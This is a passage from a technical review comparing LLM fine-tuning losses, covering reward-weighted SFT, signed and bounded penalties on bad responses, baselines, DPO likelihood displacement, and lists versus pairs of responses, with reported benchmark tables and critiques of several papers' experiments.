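Zhu and colleagues' method modifies Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced. DFT multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability the policy gives that token. SFT produces large gradients for low-probability tokens, because a small change in a tiny probability is a large change in its logarithm. Under DFT, a token with a probability of 1% contributes a hundredth of the gradient it would under SFT.

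This weighting trains the policy most on what it already assigns high probability, which raises that probability further and shrinks the effective sample size. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT gives a tighter bound on the expected reward than SFT whenever the policy assigns different probabilities to the training examples, but they find that DFT moves the policy far from the original model. Anchored SFT (ASFT) adds a penalty of λ KL(π_base‖π), where π_base is the frozen original model and λ is 0.05.

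The table gives average accuracies for Llama 2 7B trained on 10,000 medical or 10,000 coding examples, and for Qwen2.5 7B trained on 100,000 mathematics examples, with each model tested in the domain it was trained on.

| Method | Medicine | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| SFT with the KL penalty | 31.0 | – | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
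| ASFT | 42.0 | 27.0 | 30.5 |

The penalty did not improve plain SFT, so the gains in medicine and mathematics come from combining the penalty with DFT's weights. With 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT (27.7 against 27.2). In medicine, ASFT almost matched the reinforcement learning method DAPO, which scored 42.3, and took 0.65 hours compared with DAPO's 21.6. Because it loads the original model, ASFT used more than twice as much memory as SFT, but a version that trains only a small set of added parameters avoided this and still scored 39.5. Reversing the order of the two models in the penalty worked less well, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the same difference between covering a distribution and concentrating on part of it.

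DFT and ASFT are designed for demonstrations that are all worth imitating, and their weights don't depend on rewards. In the running example, D would get more weight than A because D's tokens are more probable on average. To train on a scored list, developers would have to filter it first or multiply these weights by reward-based ones.

### Putting the score in the prompt

A model can also learn from poor responses if it knows that they are poor. In score-conditioned SFT, developers add each response's reward to the prompt and train with the ordinary SFT loss:

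$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x, r)$$

D is then an example of a response that scores −1. All four responses have full weight, so the effective sample size is 4. When the model is in use, the system puts a high score in every prompt.

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Hu, Tao and colleagues compared this with filtering and reward weighting. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 responses from instruction and preference datasets, and rescaled the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. GPT-4 then rated answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

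| Method | GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering, rewards above 0 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward weighting, beta of 5 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Score in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

In a human evaluation of helpfulness, which did not consider truthfulness, conditioning on the score again matched PPO. Filtering came next, followed by the starting model and then reward weighting.

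Reward weighting probably did poorly because beta was too high. Most of the rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5. With beta at 5, those extremes get weights of 0.61 and 1.65, so even one of the worst responses counted more than a third as much as one of the best. If the rewards were roughly normally distributed, the effective sample size was 96% of the dataset. The model was imitating nearly everything, including responses that people had rejected. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, it answered only "Technological progress". The experiment shows that imitating nearly all the responses works badly, but it leaves open whether reward weighting would work better with a lower beta, for which Hu and colleagues report no results.

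A weakness of conditioning on scores is that the loss does not specify how the model should respond to scores it has never seen. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5 in every test prompt, which was higher than almost any score in the training data, so the model had to extrapolate. On a question about time management, it gave sensible, organised advice for a score of 5, but for a score of −5 it wrote about Python code for differential equations.

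## What happens when bad responses get a negative weight?

If every weight is positive, reward-weighted SFT never pushes D down directly. A simple change is to use the reward itself as the weight, even when it is negative:

$$L = -r \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With a reward of −1, D's loss is log π(D|*x*), and training lowers it by making D less probable.

### A loss with no floor

In the version of the running example where every response has 100 tokens, A has a weight of 1, so its loss starts at 100 and reaches zero if the model always writes A. D's loss starts at −90. Each halving of D's probability lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, whether that probability is one in ten or one in 10⁶⁰. Making A more likely can lower the total loss by at most 100, but making D less likely can lower it without limit, so training can keep pushing D's probability down long after users have stopped seeing D. Du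 and colleagues kept VAR's weights positive for this reason.

The problem is worse with stored responses than with fresh samples, because the model trains on each stored response again in every pass over the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* tested the signed loss on stored responses by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and each received +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions were degenerate.

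### Does the gradient explode?

*RIFT* blames such collapses on an exploding gradient. Its theorem says that the derivative of the loss with respect to the response's probability is −*r*/π, which grows without limit as π approaches zero. The calculation is correct, but training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The network outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a token *v* with probability *p*ᵥ and logit *z*ᵥ, and any other token *u*, the derivatives are

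$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = -r\,(1 - p_v), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_u} = r\, p_u$$

With a reward of −1, neither derivative is larger than 1 in size, because the softmax contributes a factor of *p*ᵥ that cancels the 1/*p*ᵥ from the logarithm. Ordinary SFT has the same unbounded derivative with respect to probability when a good response is very unlikely, and it trains without trouble.

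With a positive weight, the gradient on a token's logit shrinks to zero as the token becomes certain, but with a negative weight it grows to its full size as the token becomes rare and then stays there. The logit keeps falling, and every step also changes parameters that the model uses for its good responses. The second half of the theorem, that the loss has no lower bound, therefore explains the collapse better than the first half. *RIFT* reports no run with the plain signed loss, so its experiments can't show which explanation is right.

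The derivatives also show where the lost probability goes. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training penalizes the third. Their logits change in proportion to +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, so the first token becomes more likely relative to the second, although nothing in the data compares them. When the third token has almost no probability left, the proportions are about +0.67, +0.33 and −1, and further penalties mainly concentrate probability on the token that was already most likely.

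### RIFT's penalty on plain probability

RIFT keeps the logarithm for good responses and replaces it with the plain probability for bad ones:

$$L_{\text{RIFT}} = -\sum_{r_i > 0} r_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{r_i < 0} r_i\, \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The replacement comes from the approximation log *u* ≈ *u* − 1, which is accurate when *u* is close to 1. It is a poor approximation for small *u*, but it has the desired effect of limiting how much the loss can fall as a bad response becomes rarer. A bad response with a reward of −1 now has a loss between 0 and 1.

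The table compares how strongly the two penalties push down the logit of a token in a bad response. The reward is −1, and the loss treats each token separately.

| Token's probability | Logarithm | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Zhu and colleagues, who trained models on wrong answers alone, analyze the same per-token penalty. They point out that it barely affects the routine grammar in a wrong answer, because the model predicts those tokens with near certainty. Measured at the logits, *RIFT*'s penalty is strongest for tokens with a probability of one half and very weak for tokens the model is nearly sure of, although the paper describes it as strongest for confident errors.

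The benefit depends on applying the penalty to individual tokens. RIFT's formulas use the probability of the whole response, which is tiny for any response of normal length. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and D's is about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so D's gradient would be about 10³⁹ times weaker than A's. RIFT would then amount to SFT on all the correct responses. An appendix discusses the penalty in terms of tokens, so the code may apply it that way, but the paper does not make this clear.

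*RIFT* also proves that its loss gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof divides the loss by the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any training response. For D, this multiplies the loss by about 10³⁹, which makes the bound too loose to be informative.

### How well does RIFT work?

In the main experiments, each model wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, or 4,000 from the larger NuminaMath collection. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −0.2. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

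| Model and training problems | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

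RIFT came first in all six settings. On the first row it also beat KTO, which scored 35.8 and learns from single responses labeled good or bad. RIFT's lead over rejection sampling on that row, 11.4 points, is misleadingly large, since it is between 1.8 and 3.9 points in the other five settings. The rejection sampling baseline on the first row was probably a poor run, because it gained 3 points from about 16,000 correct answers to MATH problems, while the same model gained 13 points from about 11,000 correct answers to NuminaMath problems.

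RIFT trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and rejection sampling at 10⁻⁵, five times as high, which weakens the comparison between them. If the penalty uses whole-response probabilities, the learning rate could explain most of RIFT's lead. The average score was 37.5 with a reward of −0.2 for wrong answers, 36.8 with −0.5 and 37.2 with −0.8, with standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.6. *RIFT* presents this as robustness, but the scores would also barely change if the penalty had no effect.

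DPO was also at a disadvantage because each of its training pairs matched a model's answer with the dataset's reference solution, and the model's answer was preferred whenever it was correct. Much of DPO's training therefore lowered the probability of correct reference solutions. A fairer test would have paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model.

The paper's largest reported gain, 19.1 points in the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, is also unreliable. The rejection-sampling row used to calculate it is identical to the average-accuracy row of a different model.

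Outside mathematics, *RIFT* trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. The model's average over three benchmarks was 28.0 before training, 31.4 after DPO and 33.2 after RIFT. On IFEval, the benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions, the two methods scored almost the same, at 18.3 and 18.6. The memory saving over DPO is better established. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RIFT needed 20.1 GB and DPO, which has to load a reference model, needed 43.3 GB. Rejection sampling needed 18.1 GB.

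### Penalties that start strong and fade

Dividing a bad response's probability by its value at sampling time solves the problem of scale. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, or TOPR, does this in effect. It uses the same ratio ρ as GRPO, a response's current probability divided by its original one, and moves the parameters along

$$\sum_{r_i \ge 0} r_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{r_i < 0} \min(\rho_i, 1)\, r_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

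Good responses always have full weight, as in SFT. Bad responses also start with full weight, because ρ starts at 1. Their weight then falls in proportion to their probability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that this keeps the objective bounded. If the weight on bad responses had any minimum above zero, the objective could again increase without limit.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, reached a similar penalty by treating wrong answers as data for a supervised loss. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its correct and incorrect answers. If *c* is the share of correct answers to a question, then

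$$\pi_{\text{old}} = c\,\pi^+ + (1 - c)\,\pi^-$$

where π⁺ is the distribution of correct answers and π⁻ that of incorrect ones. The model under training should become π⁺. Solving the equation for π⁻ turns any guess about π⁺ into a guess about the incorrect answers, and SFT on those incorrect answers then improves the guess about π⁺. The losses are

$$\text{correct: } -\log \rho \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect: } -\log \frac{1 - c\,\rho}{1 - c}$$

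If half the answers are correct, a wrong answer's loss starts at 0 and falls to −0.69 as the model's probability of writing that answer falls to zero. Under the plain signed loss, halving that probability once would lower the loss by the same amount. The initial push on a wrong answer is *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the fraction of answers that are correct. With one correct answer out of eight, each of the seven wrong answers gets a push of one seventh, so together they balance the push on the correct one. When every sample comes from the current model, a suitable weight on each question makes the update identical to GRPO's.

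The next table shows the push on a wrong answer, relative to its initial size, as the answer's probability falls. The DPO row assumes that beta is 0.1 and that the preferred answer's probability has not changed.

| Answer's probability relative to the start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed log-probability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
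| Negative-aware fine-tuning, half correct | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| GRPO, clipped at 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DPO is much closer to the signed loss than to the other methods. With a low beta, it keeps pushing down an answer that has already become a hundred times less likely. TOPR's push fades quickly for long answers. If each of 100 tokens becomes 2% less likely, the push on the whole answer falls to 13% of its original size. Chen and colleagues avoid this by applying their loss to each token separately.

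The penalty also needed a limit in the other direction. If a wrong answer becomes more likely during training, 1 − *cρ* can approach zero, and the push against that answer can become very large. The experiments worked best with a cap that prevented this sharp growth, which is more evidence that penalizing wrong answers too strongly does damage.

In the GSM8K experiment where the signed loss failed, TOPR improved steadily and finished well above DPO. PPO improved little because its clipping soon removed most of the stored responses from the update.

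### Moving the line between good and bad

Another way to protect the model is to give fewer responses a negative weight. The weight in REINFORCE is *r* − *V*, where *V* is a baseline, usually the average reward. With fresh samples, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, only its noise. With stored samples, it determines what the policy finally learns. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the result for a policy that can set the probability of each response separately. If *V* is below the sampling policy's average reward, training converges to

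$$\pi(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)}{\bar r_\mu - V}$$

where μ is the sampling policy, r̄_μ is its average reward and τ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If *V* equals the average reward, the policy keeps only the response with the largest μ(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), or several if they tie.

The running example shows why giving bad responses a negative weight is dangerous. Suppose an older policy writes B 70% of the time and A, C and D 10% of the time each, for an average reward of 0.8. The table shows the final result of training on its samples.

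| | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling policy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| *V* = −1 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0 | 1.11 |
| *V* = 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 1.19 |
| *V* = 0.8, the average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

With the usual baseline, the policy ends up producing only B. It drops A, the best response, because A was rare in the samples, and later rounds of sampling can never restore it. With *V* at 0, the policy keeps A, and its odds against B double in each later round. With *V* at −1, those odds grow by only 50% per round. Arnal and colleagues prove more generally that a low baseline always improves the policy but can be slow, while a baseline that is too high can permanently eliminate the best response.

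They advise favouring good responses when the samples are old. Another policy's failures are less informative, because the current policy might never have made them.

Lowering the baseline by an amount δ adds δ to every response's weight. In the example with equal probabilities, the usual weights are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and a δ of 0.5 makes them +2, +1, 0 and −1. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both note, the new loss is the original loss plus SFT on all the samples, good and bad, which keeps the policy close to the one that generated them. With δ at 1.5 or more, no weight is negative and the method becomes reward-weighted SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues against lowering the baseline this way because a baseline low enough to guarantee stability also removes anything the model could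 learn from the bad responses.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 and GRPO 46.4. The lowered baseline scored higher on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2 versus 70.2), and 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Even when the weights sum to zero, the responses' contributions to the loss can become unbalanced. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that each response contributes its weight times its negative log-probability, and that training makes the log-probabilities of failures more negative. Suppose A and D have weights of +1.5 and −1.5, and their average log-probabilities are now −0.5 and −3. A then contributes 0.75 to the loss and D contributes −4.5. According to *ASymPO*, this mismatch can destabilize training when the algorithm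 doesn't have the sampling policy's probabilities to use as a common scale.

### How much do the failures add?

The experiments in *NFT* answer this question fairly clearly for mathematics, because Chen and colleagues trained all the methods on the same problems with the same infrastructure. Every method sampled new answers throughout training. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

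| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling, correct answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Repeated DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Correct answers alone provided about 80% of the improvement at both sizes. Wrong answers added 3.4 points to the smaller model's score and 6.4 to the larger one's. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already learn well from correct answers, so their mistakes become the more useful part of the data. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in their pretraining. Chen and colleagues relate the strength of the simple baseline to earlier studies, including *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* by Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), which suggest that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies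 abilities a large model already has.

GRPO beat rejection sampling by only 1.2 points at 7 billion parameters. Negative weights therefore don't guarantee a large gain, and the details of the method matter about as much as the decision to include bad responses.

Single-attempt accuracy also shows only part of the effect, because training on correct answers alone makes a model's answers less varied. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on fresh samples. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. In the last row, correct answers were given a tenth of their normal weight.

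| Trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on correct answers alone lowered the MATH score with 256 attempts per problem by 5.7 points, while training on wrong answers alone did not lower it. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each difference in the last column amounts to a few problems.

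Penalties can teach a model to solve problems only if the right answer is already among its plausible alternatives. Zhu and colleagues trained their second model, Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. The model scored 94.5 on MATH with the mode on. With it off, training on wrong answers alone brought the score to 94.0, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement. The penalties recovered an ability the model already had. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior knowledge of the task.

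Researchers disagree about whether correct or wrong answers should count more. Zhu and colleagues cut the weight of correct answers to a tenth, while *RIFT* cut the weight of wrong answers to a fifth and Arnal and colleagues recommend favouring successes. The age of the samples explains much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used fresh samples, so a mistake stopped receiving penalties once the model stopped making it. The other two papers dealt with stored samples, for which the penalties continue even after the model stops making the mistake.

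Results from TOPR support this explanation, because the method trains on stored samples but lets the penalties fade. Adjusting its baseline changes the effective balance between correct and wrong answers, and accuracy on GSM8K peaked when correct answers made up only 10–20% of the effective total. The peak stayed there whether the dataset itself contained 10% or 50% correct answers. Over repeated rounds, keeping one correct answer per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for random selection. On the harder MATH problems, this selection rule helped less in early rounds, when the model had few correct answers to spare.

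### When the preferred response loses probability too

A bounded penalty limits how far a bad response's probability falls, but it doesn't determine which responses become more likely instead. In DPO, even the preferred response can become less likely, as it did in Tajwar and colleagues' Pythia run. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the probability can move to responses with the opposite meaning.

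In their simplest experiments, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. When the two words had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the preferred word also lost probability, but mostly to variants of itself, such as a lower-case "yes".

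The cause is how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. For example, the vectors might have a single axis for negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −0.5, so the update lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

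For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the same analysis. Add up the model's internal states over all the token positions in each response, and call the sums *H*⁺ for the preferred response and *H*⁻ for the other. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. Higher scores mean more similar responses. On UltraFeedback, the score correctly ranked groups of pairs by how much probability their preferred responses lost in training. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not.

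The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training had made one way of refusing less likely, and some of that probability had moved to compliance.

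Adding an SFT term on the preferred response prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. DPO also worked on a different set of pairs, in which people had labeled responses from various models, because the two responses in each pair differed more.

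The filter discards at least 85% of the pairs, which is a drawback for methods that aim to use every response. Ranked lists probably contain many of the risky pairs, because responses ranked next to each other are often similar. For example, if all four responses to an unsafe request are refusals, all six pairs are of the kind that caused the drop. A loss that labels each response as acceptable or not would avoid the problem in this case, because it would give all four refusals a positive weight.

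## Do more responses per prompt beat one well-chosen pair?

Sampling more responses per prompt can help training in two ways. The best response gets better, which is useful even if developers discard the others, and the others can also be included in the loss. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of two samples scores 0.56σ above the mean on average, the best of five 1.16σ, the best of eight 1.42σ, and the best of 200 scores 2.75σ above it. An experiment that compares lists of eight with random pairs mixes the two benefits, so it can't show whether including the six extra responses in the loss helps.

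### Lists against pairs

In one LiPO test, Liu and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter T5 model on lists of Reddit post summaries, varying the list size from two upward. Most losses, including DPO on all pairs and the Plackett-Luce loss, did better with longer lists than with pairs. Only LiPO-λ, which gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the list, improved steadily as the lists grew. Liu and colleagues plotted these results without giving the values, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

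The longer lists probably also had better responses at the top, which could explain part of the gain. Liu and colleagues sampled from the SFT model, and if their lists of two were two random samples, moving to lists of eight raised the quality of the best response by almost one standard deviation.

Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test of their reward-matching losses at NVIDIA. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and used 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM both scored the training responses and judged the trained models. Using the same model for both makes the test circular as a measure of quality, but it is a suitable way to measure how well a loss trains a model to match a known judge's preferences. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, on held-out prompts from the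 same source and on prompts from AlpacaEval.

| Model and distance | Held-out, 2 responses | Held-out, 4 responses | AlpacaEval, 2 responses | AlpacaEval, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, KL | 69.1 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| 8B, squared | 63.3 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| 70B, KL | 78.7 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| 70B, squared | 72.1 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

Across the eight comparisons, the average change from two responses to four was less than 0.1 points. Average reward rose in six of the eight, but the mean increase was only about 0.01, while training had raised the reward by 0.16 to 0.31.

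Each pair in this test already contained the highest-scoring sample and another chosen at random. Increasing to four responses therefore mainly tested the second benefit, which was almost zero. The test didn't go beyond four responses, so it doesn't show whether eight or sixteen would have helped.

The same experiments suggest that small benchmarks can miss differences between models. Sun and colleagues also trained one model on the chatbot prompts and another on synthetic ones. Their judge clearly separated the two, but the models' MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show any difference. Chen and colleagues relied partly on MT-Bench when they reported a gain of 1.6 points, on a 100-point scale, from using four UltraFeedback responses.

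More recent results favour groups. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It sampled responses to each prompt from several models, scored them with a reward model and kept the top eight and bottom eight (or eight in total for the largest model). The losses contrasted the two halves but ignored the order within each half. All four group losses, including MPO, consistently beat DPO on a single pair and fine-tuning on the good responses alone. Group losses also did better when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own answers to mathematics problems, sorted into right and wrong.

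However, DPO's single pair in the main comparison was chosen at random. A random member of the top eight is on average worse than the best response, so DPO lost some of the first benefit as well as the second. Leng and colleagues also found that group training could collapse without an SFT term on the good responses. Every method in the main comparison included this term.

### Growing margins, unchanged answers

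Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, went much further, with 5 to 100 responses per prompt. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, contrasts the best response with one other in each step. It picks the other response *i* with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_{j \geq 2} e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

where the sum covers every response except the best. During training, γ rises from −5 to 5. In the running example, the method first picks D as the loser more than 99% of the time, then chooses evenly among B, C and D when γ is 0, and by the end picks B more than 99% of the time. The number of responses is thus the size of the pool the loser comes from, and the loss never covers the whole list.

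Zou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HH-RLHF prompts and compared their method with DPO trained on the best and worst responses from the same pool. The rewards in the table come from a reward model that was not used in training.

| Responses in the pool | Margin, best–worst | Margin, HPS | Reward, best–worst | Reward, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.432 | 0.431 |
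| 20 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.65 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.72 | 0.431 | 0.430 |

With Hard Preference Sampling, the margin grew more than fourfold while the reward and the BLEU score stayed flat, with BLEU ending between 0.224 and 0.232 at every pool size. The margin is the gap between two log-ratios (without the factor beta) on a pair of existing texts. It does not measure what the model produces, although Zou and colleagues read the larger margins as a sign that the model produces fewer harmful responses.

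Suppose training leaves A's probability unchanged and makes D a million times less likely. The margin between them rises by 13.8. But in the version of the example with 100-token responses, no user would notice, because the model wrote D only about once in 10³⁹ attempts before this training. The margin can even rise while A becomes less likely, provided that D's probability falls by a larger factor.

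Margins also tend to grow as a policy moves away from the reference model. With pools of 100, the KL divergence on the preferred responses was 11.8 for Hard Preference Sampling and 8.5 for best-against-worst DPO. The Hard Preference Sampling loss itself widens the margin a little more, because it multiplies the loser's term by the number of other responses in the pool so that one sample represents all of them. At the start of training, this makes the gradient weight on each response 0.80 with a pool of five and 0.99 with a pool of 100, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO.

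The flat rewards are weak evidence too. The model's reward was 0.425 before training, and no method raised it by more than 0.007. Zou and colleagues also scored the best of five answers to each prompt, which can hide changes in the typical answer. Direct comparisons between methods showed larger differences. With pools of 100 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, Hard Preference Sampling beat best-against-worst DPO in 59% of cases on HH-RLHF and lost in 14%. Twenty people also rated answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.93 for Hard Preference Sampling, 3.82 for best-against-worst DPO, 3.69 for the Plackett-Luce loss on the ranked list, and 3.63 for the starting model. These results support choosing the loser carefully, but they don't show that a pool of 100 is better than a pool of five, because the raters saw answers from models trained with only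 one pool size.

### Which response should lose?

*Finding the Sweet Spot* found that sampling more responses did not reliably help any of four models when DPO used only the best and worst response to each prompt, the obvious pair to choose. It tested 5 to 200 samples per UltraFeedback prompt on two models based on Llama 3 8B and two based on Mistral 7B. A reward model scored the samples, and AlpacaEval 2 measured the results. As the number of samples grew, the Llama base model's score fluctuated, the Llama Instruct model's fell steadily, and the Mistral Instruct model's rose slightly before it fell.

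To find out why, the researchers took 200 samples per prompt and marked seven points on the reward scale: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained 84 models, four for each of the 21 possible pairs of points. Pairing a response near μ + 2σ with one near μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. For the Llama Instruct model, this pair gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than the usual pairing of the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses. Preferring a response at μ + 2σ over one at μ + σ gave only 34.6%. Even the weakest pairs did not make the models worse than they were before training.

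Among 200 normally distributed rewards, μ − 2σ is roughly the fifth-lowest score, so moving from the worst response to the fifth-worst has a surprisingly large effect. Training loss fell lowest on the best-worst pairs even though the resulting models were not the best, and the researchers suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 samples may also be broken text that the policy can learn to avoid without learning much about ordinary answers.

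Their practical rule takes the best of all *n* samples as the winner and the worst of only five as the loser. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but with normal rewards it averages just 1.16σ below the mean. The rule comes closer to matching the gap between the two responses in their best pair, which is 4σ. With 200 samples, it separates winner and loser by about 3.9σ, while the best and worst of 200 are about 5.5σ apart. The experimental results may therefore reflect the distance between winner and loser as much as the loser's own position.

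Under this rule, scores rose for all four models as *n* increased from 5 to 200, except for a small drop for Llama Instruct at the end. The table shows results for Llama Instruct with 400 samples. The first row is a published result from the SimPO team.

| Pair | Samples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
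| Best and worst | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Best, and worst of five | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |

A badly chosen loser lowered the score by seven points. Sampling 80 times as many responses and choosing the loser well raised it by one to three points over the five-sample baseline. That gain, which reflects only the first benefit, is small for so much extra sampling.

*DCRM* (2025) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It trained Llama 2 7B Chat on one pair per prompt, chosen by its own measure of pair quality. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 12.6 before training, 22.4 when pairs were chosen from five responses, and 23.4 when they were chosen from eight. The paper attributes the diminishing returns to the limited variety of responses from a single model.

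### Choosing several losers

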